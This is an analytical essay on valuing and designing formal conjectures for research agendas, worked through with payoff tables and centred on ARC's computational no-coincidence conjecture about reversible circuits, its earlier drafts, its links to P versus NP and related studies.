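| Credence | Best option now | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff with an answer | Value of the answer | What would change the group's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leave | 5.4 | 6.8 | 1.4 | Proof |
| 0.5 | Hedge | 5.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | Either answer |
| 0.7 | Commit | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1.8 | Refutation |
| 0.95 | Commit | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 | Refutation |

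The answer is worth most, about 2.6, at a credence of 4/7, the point where the group would switch from its fallback to committing. At a credence of 0.95, the answer is worth very little. A refutation would still save the group from a payoff of 0, but the group expects a refutation only one time in 20.

These are upper limits because they assume that the answer arrives in time to be useful and settles the claim completely. If there is only a 20% chance that it arrives in time, the 2.5 falls to 0.5. An imperfect formal statement would shift the group's credence by less, perhaps too little to move it past 1/3 or 4/7. The group also has to subtract what the mathematicians' time would have been worth elsewhere.

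The value of a refutation depends on what researchers would gain by leaving for other work, which is easy to neglect. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that very few other opportunities compete with the next few years at ARC. If he is right, ARC's researchers would gain less from leaving than people with better alternatives would. He also thinks that if ARC's plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. An early refutation is worth more than a late one because researchers have more time left for other work.

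### Why a two-sided conjecture needs three options

In the example, the two answers lead the group to different decisions, which is to be expected when a group is hedging. Suppose instead that a hedging group would leave after either a proof or a refutation. Leaving must then have a higher payoff than hedging whether the claim is true or false. It therefore has a higher expected payoff at every credence, including the present one, so the group should leave now without waiting for an answer.

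So if both answers would move a group off its present course, they must move it to different options. A two-sided conjecture requires at least three options: one to take after a proof, one to take after a refutation, and the present course, which must be a hedge that is best only while the group is unsure of the answer.

This argument has exceptions. It covers only what people learn from the answer itself, but a proof may also introduce a technique that is useful whether or not anyone cared about the claim. It also assumes that people are already making the best choice they can, when the group may have chosen its present course badly and need an excuse to abandon it.

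A group can't create a good hedge just by splitting its staff between two plans. If payoffs were proportional to the number of people, putting half the staff on each of the other options in the example would give 6.5 if the claim is true and 3 if it is false. Such a mixture is never better than both of the pure options, whatever the group's credence in the claim. The hedge in the example gives slightly more, 7 and 4. This could happen because the first few people on each plan achieve the most, or because having a fallback ready saves a year of preparation. A group that can't point to any such advantage should probably be committing or leaving already, in which case its conjecture is one-sided.

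However, one-sided conjectures can be worth more than two-sided ones. Suppose the payoffs from hedging were only 5 and 2. A group with a credence of 0.5 would then commit, with an expected payoff of 5, and a proof would not change its strategy. But the answer would now be worth 3 instead of 2.5, because the group would be taking a larger risk while it waited. A good hedge makes a conjecture two-sided but its answer less valuable. Two-sided conjectures are worth looking for because the work is useful whichever way it turns out, even though they don't always have the highest expected value.

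### Believers and sceptics

Either answer to a conjecture can change what some people in a field do, even when the conjecture is one-sided for each group and nobody is hedging. Suppose believers give the claim a probability of 0.9 and have committed to the agenda, sceptics give it 0.1 and have left, and both accept the payoffs in the example. A proof would bring the sceptics back, and a refutation would make the believers leave.

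Each camp undervalues the answer by the other's standards. The believers value it at only 0.6, because they are 90% sure it will confirm their choice, and the sceptics value it at 0.7 for a similar reason. An outsider with a credence of 0.5 would value the answer at 3 for the believers and 3.5 for the sceptics. Both camps may therefore be reluctant to spend much time on a conjecture that a neutral funder would gladly pay to have settled.

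The unique games conjecture seems to be in roughly this position. Aaronson reports no firm consensus on whether it is true, in contrast to P ≠ NP, on which complexity theorists largely agree. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported mixed reactions to its own conjecture, which may therefore be in a similar position. If so, a proof might persuade some of the doubters to work on explanations of neural networks, even if ARC itself carried on as before.

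Two camps may disagree about the payoffs as well as about whether the conjecture is true. A forum post, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. If a sceptic filled in a believer's table this way and would still abandon the agenda after a proof, the two would disagree about what the agenda could achieve, and the conjecture couldn't settle that.

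### How much a proof can add

A group usually hopes that a proof will make its whole plan more likely to succeed, but the improvement has a ceiling. Let S be the success of the plan and C the claim. If the plan can succeed only when the claim is true, then P(S) = P(C) · P(S given C), and therefore

P(S given C) = P(S) / P(C).

If a plan can succeed only when claim C is true, learning that C is true multiplies the plan's chance of success by 1/P(C), where P(C) is the probability assigned to C beforehand. If the plan could also succeed when C is false, the multiplier is smaller.

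If Christiano were 95% confident in a claim necessary for ARC's success, a proof would raise his 10% estimate of ARC's chance of success to about 10.5%. If he were 40% confident, a proof would raise it to 25%. A refutation would reduce it to zero in both cases. The 95% and 40% are illustrative figures, not Christiano's, chosen to resemble his safer and his riskier bet.

He also roughly estimates that over the next few years ARC might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If this reduction of 0.4 percentage points grew in proportion to ARC's chance of success, proving the 95% claim would raise it to 0.42 points, and proving the 40% claim would raise it to 1 point. Even the larger figure isn't a reason to choose the 40% claim if nobody can state it precisely.

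The ceiling explains why people tend to get one-sided conjectures when they formalise a claim they already believe. They have usually planned as if the claim were true, so they learn little from a proof and have no reason to change their plans. With the payoffs in the worked example, a group with a credence of 95% has already committed, while one at 40% is hedging and would change its plans on either answer. ARC's conjecture, which expresses the safer of Christiano's two bets, is one-sided, as we would expect.

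A group that strongly disbelieves a claim has probably already abandoned the research that depends on it, and only a proof would bring it back. Conjectures are most likely to be two-sided when the people who would act on them are unsure whether they are true.

A proof can exceed the ceiling if it provides more than the knowledge that the claim is true. For example, someone might prove ARC's conjecture by constructing a verifier that researchers could use immediately. Finding such a proof is less likely than the conjecture being true, so its ceiling is higher. The group should put the two kinds of proof in separate rows of its table, since they would lead to different work.

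### Measuring how informative a question is

Few people can say offhand how much an answer would change their minds, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to do so for questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen. The team turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions for a yes or no answer.

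Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction was unlikely, first judged each question in about a minute. They then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set, estimating how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely extinction would be if it were. The researchers got ratings for 13 of their own questions and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

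McCaslin and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but for a change in belief, with no payoffs or options involved. Their measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecaster's estimate of extinction moves from p to q, the divergence is

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The researchers calculate this for a yes and for a no, then average the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. They divide that average by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the question should resolve on average.

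By this measure, nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The scores were low in absolute terms. Answering the best new question, about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people and the world responding ineffectively, would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3%. Answering the best popular question, about OpenAI solving the alignment of superintelligent systems, would reduce it by 0.28%.

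These averages depend heavily on individual forecasters. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or similar parts of life. One superforecaster gave this only a 0.5% probability, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person the question would resolve 25% of the uncertainty, while several others would barely have changed their estimates. The ceiling, which McCaslin and colleagues mention in a footnote, applies here too. With these probabilities, the estimate could have risen to at most 0.1%/0.5%, or 20%.

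The most informative question also depended on whom the researchers asked. A separate group of 11 experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, answered some of the same questions. The most informative one for them was whether the world would still lack an aligned, generally capable AI system in 2070. Learning the answer would resolve 14.7% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters', who on average thought a yes would make extinction slightly *less* likely. The researchers suspect the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that no generally capable AI existed, aligned or not. Anyone choosing a conjecture for a divided field should expect similar differences and ask both camps.

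The same calculation works for the chance that an agenda succeeds. If that chance is 10%, settling a necessary claim believed with 95% probability would resolve about 1.7% of the uncertainty about success, almost all of it from the small chance of a refutation. Settling one believed with 40% probability would resolve about 31%. A research group could get these figures by asking its members a few minutes of questions.

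McCaslin and colleagues provide some evidence that people find more informative questions when they deliberately ask what would change someone's mind. The comparison somewhat favored this method, as the researchers acknowledge, because the other questions came from forecasting sites and weren't written to be informative about extinction. With so few forecasters, the researchers couldn't establish that any particular question was better than another. The method was also expensive, and many forecasters at first gave probabilities that contradicted one another.

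Their interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier ones that would change their minds less. The researchers later wished they had asked in the interviews how probable each event was. When they wrote the final questions, they adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions that would have made the answer too predictable. Someone proposing a conjecture can similarly weaken it if it is almost certainly false, or strengthen it if it is almost certainly true, as long as the new version still states a claim the agenda needs.

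The study can't show how well this works for mathematics. Its questions are about events such as deaths and company revenue, and each has a date by which someone can look up the answer. A conjecture may stay open indefinitely. The forecasters also reported how they expected to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will change them as they expected once the answers are known.

Finally, a change in belief doesn't always change what people do. In the worked example, a group whose credence fell from 0.55 to 0.40 would go on hedging, but one whose credence fell from 0.35 to 0.30 would leave. The first shift would score higher on FRI's measure, although only the second affects the research. A group choosing a conjecture needs to know its own thresholds as well as how much it expects to learn.

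## Making the formal statement track the informal claim

The calculations so far assumed that proving or refuting a conjecture settles the informal claim behind it. In practice, a mathematician settles only the formal statement, which could be true when the informal claim is false, or the reverse. ARC has described several drafts it abandoned before reaching its conjecture, and most of them failed because a proof or refutation would not have settled the informal claim.

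### From coincidences to counting

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks what it can mean to call an unproved statement probably true when it is already either true or false. He suggests that mathematicians are really judging how likely it is that a reason exists. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits of π without finding a pattern, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for a bias that starts only after those digits. To get from "there is no reason for a bias" to "there is no bias", he needs his no-coincidence principle, which rules out outrageous coincidences that happen for no reason.

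One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925 to 14 decimal places. It is this close to an integer because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the integers 640320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny. Without that explanation, the closeness would look like a one-in-a-trillion accident, since numbers built from π, e and square roots usually have fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

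Small coincidences can happen for no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime, although only about 7% of numbers that size are. He also restricts the principle to natural statements, because an artificial statement can have a coincidence built into it.

Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, so ARC replaced it with counting. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a statement, and each such statement has a 1% chance of being true. Of the 1,024 possible statements, about 10 should be true by luck. Hilton explains that ARC expects a reason only when coincidences are much more common than this kind of count predicts. A formal version therefore needs a property so improbable that no object in the collection should have it by luck.

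This substitution already changes the claim. ARC's version covers ugly, arbitrary circuits that no mathematician would think of studying, so a counterexample made of such circuits would refute ARC's version but not Gowers's principle. The change is probably right for ARC's purposes, because trained networks are also ugly.

### The conjecture in full

The objects are reversible circuits that take in 3n bits and put out 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and an advice string, such that:

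- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

P is the outrageous coincidence. If C were a completely random shuffle of its inputs, each input ending in n zeros would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, because each has 2n other bits, so the chance that none of them does this is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

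For n = 5, the circuit has 15 bits. Each of the 1,024 relevant inputs has a 1/32 chance of a hit, so we would expect about 32 hits. The chance of no hits is about 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 5 and about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

Some circuits still have P. The simplest one flips every bit, which turns n zeros into n ones. The reason it has P is obvious, and under the conjecture every other circuit with P also has a reason that a short text can point out.

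V must never miss a circuit with P, so it has to accept many circuits without P. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then don't affect how the output ends, which leaves only 2ⁿ separate chances of a hit instead of 2²ⁿ. The chance that all of them miss, giving the circuit P, is about 1/e, or 37%. Once an advice string identifies the untouched bits, V has to accept, even though about 63% of these circuits lack P. V therefore tests whether P is plausible given the structure it has been shown.

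P can encode a great many questions, even though it looks like a narrow property. Given any ordinary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves everything unchanged if D(x) is 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) is 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) is 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. (In its footnote on this construction, ARC writes "satisfiable" where it needs "unsatisfiable". The slip is harmless, but ARC warns that this kind of wording error could affect the conjecture itself.) A circuit that searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis can be encoded in this way, and V would need advice for it too.

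### Where luck should run out

The chance of P falls extremely fast as n grows, but the number of circuits grows too, and the count has to come out right for P to be outrageous in ARC's sense. ARC's example of a random circuit has n² layers, each with n gates. Each gate takes three of the 3n wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. There are (3n)!/(6ⁿ · n!) ways to divide the wires among the gates in a layer, so the number of circuits is

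((3n)!/(6ⁿ · n!) · 40,320ⁿ) raised to the power n².

Multiplying this by e^(−2ⁿ) gives the number of circuits that should have P by luck alone.

| n | Number of circuits | Chance of P | Expected number with P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^2,423 | 2^−46 | 2^2,377 |
| 10 | 2^21,306 | 2^−1,477 | 2^19,829 |
| 15 | 2^75,769 | 2^−47,274 | 2^28,495 |
| 16 | 2^92,705 | 2^−94,548 | 2^−1,844 |
| 17 | 2^112,041 | 2^−189,097 | 2^−77,056 |

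The lucky cases stop abruptly at n = 16, where a circuit has 48 bits and 4,096 gates. (Counting different orders of the wires entering a gate separately would move the threshold to 17.) For smaller n, the informal principle gives no grounds to expect that every circuit with P has it for a reason. At n = 5, about 10⁷¹⁵ circuits should have P for no reason. These cases don't refute the formal conjecture, because V can include a fixed list of all the small circuits with P, however long.

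The notes *refuting NCP*, which record an outsider's attempts to break the principle, include the question of why the conjecture isn't trivially true if no circuit should have P once n is large enough. The estimate treats a circuit as a random shuffle, and some circuits aren't like that. At n = 16, a random draw picks any particular circuit with probability 2^−92,705. The circuit that flips every bit has P, so that circuit alone makes P more common than the estimate of 2^−94,548. The conjecture concerns exactly the cases where the estimate fails, and ARC is betting that each failure has a reason.

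The count also affects how to read some evidence from ARC. A reader asked why anyone should expect a short heuristic argument for a circuit drawn at random from all the circuits of depth n with P. ARC answered that it had tried this with small circuits and could immediately see the reason for P by looking at them. This is compatible with the 10⁷¹⁵ lucky circuits if circuits with an obvious reason are even more common.

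Of the 40,320 functions a gate can apply, 1,152 (1 in 35) either leave a given wire's bit unchanged or always flip it. If this happens in every layer to one of the last n wires, and the number of flips is odd, the wire turns 0 into 1 whatever the other bits are, and the circuit has P. For n = 5 and five layers, the probability that this happens on at least one of the last five wires is about 1 in 20 million. This is millions of times larger than 10⁻¹⁴, so with only n layers, a random circuit with P will nearly always have an obvious reason for it.

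With the 25 layers of ARC's example distribution, the same accident has a probability of about 10⁻³⁸, so most circuits with P should have it by chance unless some other kind of structure is much more common. The experiments therefore show what shallow circuits with P are typically like, but they are weak evidence for a conjecture about every circuit with P, including deep ones designed to hide why P holds.

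### Drafts that an answer would have missed

According to Hilton, ARC tried counting triangles in a random graph before it turned to circuits. The graph has three groups of n points, and each possible link between points in different groups is present with a probability of about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, there are about 3 million links and on average a million triangles, give or take about 2,000. ARC called the number of triangles outrageous if it grows faster than n^1.75 by at least a small power of n. By a naive estimate, no graph should reach an outrageous number by luck when n is large.

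The no-coincidence principle for triangles is true. A verifier can spot the outrageous graphs in time proportional to the number of links, with an advice string of similar length. (With polynomial time, it could simply count the triangles.) Hilton's hint for the general case is to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices, where each matrix records the links between two groups. Roughly, one can then subtract the average density from each matrix. If there are far too many triangles, at least one of the resulting matrices must stretch some vector much more than a random matrix would. The advice string can describe that stretching, so every outrageous graph has the same simple kind of explanation.

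Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are like determinants without the minus signs. ARC concluded that neither setting was rich enough to be interesting, even though computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. So a quantity can apparently be very hard to compute without having interesting reasons for being large.

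*refuting NCP* adds the worry that an algorithm for triangles can do the job without any advice if it gets a little more time. It accepts if any point has unusually many links, and otherwise checks every pair of neighbours of every point. This takes about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with the n^1.5 links in the graph. If advice saves so little time, we learn little about explanations from a proof that it works.

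ARC's next draft used ordinary circuits that read n bits and output one bit, with the property that the output is always 1. This draft had two faults. First, V could meet the 99% condition without any advice string by running the circuit on seven random inputs and accepting if every output was 1, because a circuit that behaved like a random function would pass less than 1% of the time. Second, random circuits don't behave like random functions. Some natural ways of generating deep circuits mostly produce ones that output the same bit for every input, and nobody needs to explain why such a circuit always outputs 1.

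The next draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. This removed the first fault, because finding an all-zero output by sampling would take around 2ⁿ attempts. The second fault remained, because a typical random circuit might avoid all zeros for ordinary reasons.

ARC's solution to the second fault was to use reversible circuits, and the evidence for it is good but incomplete. Gowers introduced random reversible circuits in 1996. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain random circuits are approximately k-wise independent, meaning that for any k distinct inputs, the outputs are distributed almost like k distinct outputs picked at random. When the gates are arranged in a brick pattern along a line of wires, the number of layers needed grows linearly with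 the number of wires and roughly quadratically with k.

Even k = 2 is enough to show that P is rare in these circuits. The number of hits then has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of no hits is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 5, however, this bound is 3%, far above 10⁻¹⁴. A much smaller bound requires a larger k and a deeper circuit, and Gay and colleagues point out that no circuit of polynomial size can achieve independence for arbitrarily large k.

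ARC relies on a stronger, unproved belief that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random permutations. Gay and colleagues report an earlier conjecture that permutations composed of reversible gates are pseudorandom once they are 4-wise independent with a small enough error. They say that every known efficient attack fails against such permutations.

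The choice of gates also matters. A reader of ARC's post noticed that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates would always map an input of all zeros to an output of all zeros. No circuit would then have P, so a verifier that rejected every circuit would make the conjecture true. ARC's example distribution avoids this by allowing all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits as gates.

In most of these cases, someone could have proved the statement without learning anything about explanations. Before publishing a conjecture, a group can test for this fault by trying to prove the draft statement in the easiest way they can find, for instance with a verifier that samples, one that ignores its advice, or one that always gives the same answer. The group should also use an argument about the objects themselves to check that the coincidence is improbable. *refuting NCP* discarded two early versions,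 about circuits and logical formulas, because they simply assumed a distribution in which the strange property was rare.

### Why 99%?

ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP, so it has to let V make some mistakes. Hilton explains why allowing them on 1% of random circuits makes such a difference. In a long random string of bits, the share of zeros is almost certain to be between 49.9% and 50.1%, but no such rule holds for all strings. V can use this kind of regularity because it doesn't have to be right about every circuit. It might begin by comparing the proportions of different gates with those expected in a random circuit, and accept anything unusual as possibly structured.

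De Bona, a computer scientist, asked whether the 99% should apply only to circuits that lack P. If exactly 1% of random circuits had P, V could make no mistakes, because it would have to accept all of those circuits and reject all the others. Hilton replied that either wording is fine as long as the share of circuits with P tends to zero. Otherwise P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

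Another reader thought 99% looked arbitrary, and ARC more or less agreed. It suspected that one could replace 99% with "all but an exponentially small fraction", or with any fixed percentage below 100 if V's running time or the length of the advice could depend on that percentage. It had chosen 99% to make a bold claim without getting into these details.

De Bona studied the question in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). Suppose that a verifier meets ARC's conditions and wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits without P. Deciding whether it wrongly accepts a given circuit C is in NP, because an input that breaks P and the advice string that led the verifier to accept C are together short evidence for a yes. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any problem in NP, so an efficient translation can turn any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P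 exactly when the verifier wrongly accepts C.

The new verifier requires one advice string for C and another for f(C). If C has P, the old verifier hasn't wrongly accepted it, so f(C) also has P and both strings exist. If the old verifier wrongly accepted C, f(C) lacks P and may have no advice string. If it has none, the new verifier correctly rejects C.

How many mistakes it corrects depends on the translation, so De Bona needs an extra assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity, that one can always choose a translation that corrects at least a fixed fraction δ of the mistakes. Under this assumption, the share of wrongly accepted circuits falls from 1% to at most (1 − δ)ᵐ × 1% after m rounds. If δ were 0.1, 44 rounds would reduce the share from 1% to 0.01%.

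The verifier's running time grows quickly with the number of rounds. If the translation turns a circuit of size s into one of size s^1.1, 44 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by about 66. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate, but only technically. De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable, though he admits that a translation might preserve the structure that fooled the verifier. He is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

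Hilton found the amplified conjecture plausible and said that an unconditional version of the result wouldn't much lower his confidence in the principle. He didn't see why the extra assumption should hold. In the discussion of *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona mentioned that under a stronger assumption, the running time might grow only with the number of digits in the error rate. At n = 5 there are about 10⁷²⁹ circuits in ARC's example, so a verifier with an error rate below 10⁻⁷²⁹ makes no mistakes, and that rate has only 729 digits. ARC's conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and most experts would expect it to be false for reasons unrelated to explanations. The ARC researcher who pointed this out thought such an equivalence unlikely, at least in a form that is easy to show.

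Any arbitrary number in a formal statement raises this issue. If the conjecture were true at 99% and false at 99.99%, ARC would have no reason to care much about the second result. De Bona's argument suggests that the choice of number affects only the resources required, if the extra assumption is right.

### What a loose fit costs

One can use the earlier payoffs to estimate the value of an imperfect statement. Committing to the agenda yields 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, hedging yields 7 or 4, and leaving yields 3 or 6. At a credence of 0.5, the group hedges, and a perfect answer would raise its expected payoff by 2.5.

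Suppose the formal statement holds with probability 0.9 if the claim is true, and with probability 0.5 if it is false. The statement holds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. A proof raises the group's credence in the claim to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, which is just enough to commit, with an expected payoff of 6.43. A refutation lowers its credence to 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, so the group leaves, with an expected payoff of 5.5. On average it gets 0.7 × 6.43 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 6.15, compared with 5.5 for hedging without an answer. The answer adds 0.65, about a quarter of what a perfect one would add.

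| Chance that the statement holds if the claim is true | Chance that it holds if the claim is false | Credence after a proof | Credence after a refutation | Value of the answer | What would change the group's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | Either answer |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.65 | Either answer |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Refutation |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.55 | Proof |

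In the third row, the statement is a little more likely to hold when the claim is false. A proof then leaves the group's credence just below 4/7, the level at which it would commit, so it keeps hedging. The conjecture is now one-sided, and its answer is worth almost nothing. In the last row, the statement is too strong and often fails even when the claim is true. After a refutation, the credence is still above 1/3, so the group doesn't leave.

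With these payoffs and a credence of 0.5, a proof changes the group's course only if the statement is more than 4/3 times as likely to hold when the claim is true as when it is false. A refutation does so only if the statement is more than twice as likely to fail when the claim is false as when it is true.

ARC thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true "for unsatisfying reasons" than false for unsatisfying reasons, so the misfit it expects is closer to the second and third rows than to the last. One possible reason is that the conjecture doesn't require the advice string to describe any structure. As ARC acknowledges, V might respond to a string that has no natural interpretation as an explanation. The conjecture also allows very long advice strings. A string whose length was the hundredth power of the circuit's size would satisfy it but be useless for a neural network.

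This mismatch mostly makes a proof weaker evidence for the informal claim, whereas ARC said a refutation might make it pivot. ARC is therefore better off than if the mismatch mostly weakened refutations. It matters more to a sceptic who has already left the agenda, because only a proof would bring that person back, and a proof might rely on some trick.

ARC could make a proof more informative by strengthening the conjecture. It believes the conjecture is probably true even if the advice string has to be almost as short as the circuit's description, and a proof of that version would be harder to dismiss. But each added requirement is another way for the formal statement to be false while the informal claim is true. Hilton has described a similar trade-off in ARC's wider work. He is comfortable defending the general idea that explanations of networks should be mathematical, but thinks ARC's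 detailed requirements for heuristic estimators are probably too specific and that ARC has focused on them too much. Someone could refute those requirements without refuting the general idea.

The table assumes the group learns only whether the statement is true. A published proof also shows why it is true, and ARC says it would want to revise the conjecture if someone found a sampling trick that made it trivial. A group that can read the proof should therefore do at least as well as the table suggests. It should still list beforehand in its table of outcomes the kinds of proof and refutation it would dismiss.

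### Circuits and trained networks

Even a perfect formalisation of explanations for circuits might have little bearing on neural networks. ARC's conjecture covers every circuit with property P, while its plan needs explanations only for networks that training produces. A refutation might rely on circuits that a cryptographer could design but gradient descent would never find. But ARC says that its belief in explanations for networks follows from a more general belief about all surprising mathematical structure. A refutation by contrived circuits would remove that argument and leave open whether networks are explainable.

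Hilton has another argument that might survive a refutation of the circuit conjecture, because it concerns only trained networks. In reply to a critic of the agenda, he wrote that training builds networks step by step through an automatic mathematical procedure, so it seems quite possible to find their explanations in a similar way. If ARC's researchers give this argument much weight, a refutation should change their views less. Hilton has also said that ARC should look for concrete cases that test its intuitions, so that it soon either stops believing them or has something more convincing to show others.

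One commenter on ARC's post argued that an abstract conjecture should at least imply the concrete result ARC wants, and sketched a version for transformers. It starts with a computable process that generates text far more predictable than random characters. A transformer has the surprising property if it predicts this text with low average loss. The conjecture would be that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every transformer with this property when given a suitable advice string, but that for 99% of random transformers, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

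This is much closer to the agenda. ARC says it wants to explain the surprising fact that a trained network has low loss, and a refutation would be directly about networks.

This version seems to bring back the flaw that made the always-one circuits unsuitable. If the process can generate text efficiently, a verifier can measure the loss on a moderate sample and accept if it is low. Random transformers predict badly on almost any text, so nearly all of them would fail. The commenter thought that testing a few inputs wouldn't be enough, since no small set of inputs can disprove a claim about an average, but the verifier doesn't need to disprove anything. It needs random numbers, or pseudorandom ones good enough to replace them, and no advice string. The transformer conjecture would probably be true, but for a reason that ARC would learn nothing from.

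This trick doesn't work on P because P is a claim that something never happens. One could write a similar conjecture about a transformer that never gives a certain output on any of an enormous set of inputs. This property would also be closer than low average loss to what ARC wants, which is to rule out rare catastrophes. But ARC would need to estimate how often a random transformer has the property by chance, and random transformers may behave no more like random functions than random ordinary circuits do.

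## Checking that an answer can arrive

A conjecture can fit its informal claim well and matter whichever way it turns out, yet still influence nobody because no answer arrives while the research is under way. The payoff calculations allowed for this with an illustrative 20% chance that the answer arrives in time. The chance may be much lower for ARC's conjecture, because a refutation would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics and ARC doesn't expect anyone to find a proof.

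### A refutation would show that P ≠ NP

ARC's conjecture is that some efficient verifier accepts every reversible circuit with property P when given suitable advice, while for 99% of random circuits no advice makes it accept. (Property P, that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros, has nothing to do with the class P.) The link to P ≠ NP takes five steps:

1. A single input can prove that a circuit lacks property P. The question "Does this circuit have property P?" is therefore in coNP.
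2. Suppose that NP = coNP. The question is then in NP too, so some efficient verifier accepts a short advice string for every circuit with the property and rejects every string for every circuit without it.
3. This verifier accepts a random circuit only if the circuit has the property. If at most 1% of random circuits do, the verifier meets both of ARC's conditions, and the conjecture is true.
4. So if the conjecture is false, NP ≠ coNP.
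5. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because an algorithm that answers a question efficiently also answers the opposite question, with yes and no swapped. So if NP ≠ coNP, then P ≠ NP.

Step 3 needs property P to be rare, but it is fairly common among the smallest circuits. When n is 1, ARC's example of a random circuit is a single gate, and 576 of the 40,320 possible gates have the property. That is 1 in 70, so a verifier that accepts every gate with the property accepts more than 1% of random circuits. The conjecture is therefore false if it is read literally as covering every n. ARC would presumably add "for large enough n" and continue the same research. A group should list this kind of refutation in advance as one it will dismiss.

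Any refutation that survives such repairs would prove that P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe this, but it is an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. ARC therefore commits to very little in the near future by saying that it may pivot after a refutation.

### Why ARC doesn't expect a proof

Mathematicians derive almost all their theorems from a standard list of axioms called ZFC. A statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. In a footnote to its post, the Alignment Research Center writes that its conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

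At n = 17, the expected number of lucky circuits is about 2^−77,056, which makes finding one incredibly unlikely but doesn't prove that none exist. A proof would have to show that the verifier misses no circuit, out of about 2^112,041 at n = 17 and far more at every larger n.

If the conjecture is true and the axioms prove nothing false, they can't refute it, so it is independent of them if it also has no proof. ARC has reasons to think no proof exists, but this is a guess and could be wrong. For example, a proof that NP = coNP would also prove the conjecture, and someone might find a verifier whose success follows from a theorem about circuits.

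If ARC is right, this conjecture will get a formal answer only if someone proves that P ≠ NP. A group could fill in every row of its table of outcomes for the conjecture and remain in the "no answer" row for as long as the group exists.

### Why a counterexample is hard to write down

One reader of ARC's post thought nobody could prove a counterexample. A verifier can store a list of exceptions, so a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, along with a proof that each one has property P. But that proof would be finite, and with small changes it could serve as the advice string for any circuit in the family.

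We can derive a similar conclusion without mentioning proofs, using an argument that isn't in ARC's post. Let V treat its advice string as a program. V runs the program for a limited time, say the square of the circuit's size, and accepts if the program prints the circuit and is at least 10 bits shorter than the circuit's ordinary description.

At n = 17, an ordinary description of a circuit takes about 112,041 bits. Fewer than 2^112,032 programs are short enough to qualify, and each prints at most one circuit. Advice can therefore make V accept at most about 1 circuit in 512, which satisfies ARC's second condition. V also satisfies the first condition if every large circuit with property P has a short description that runs quickly. Refuting the conjecture therefore requires at least showing that some large circuit with property P has no such description.

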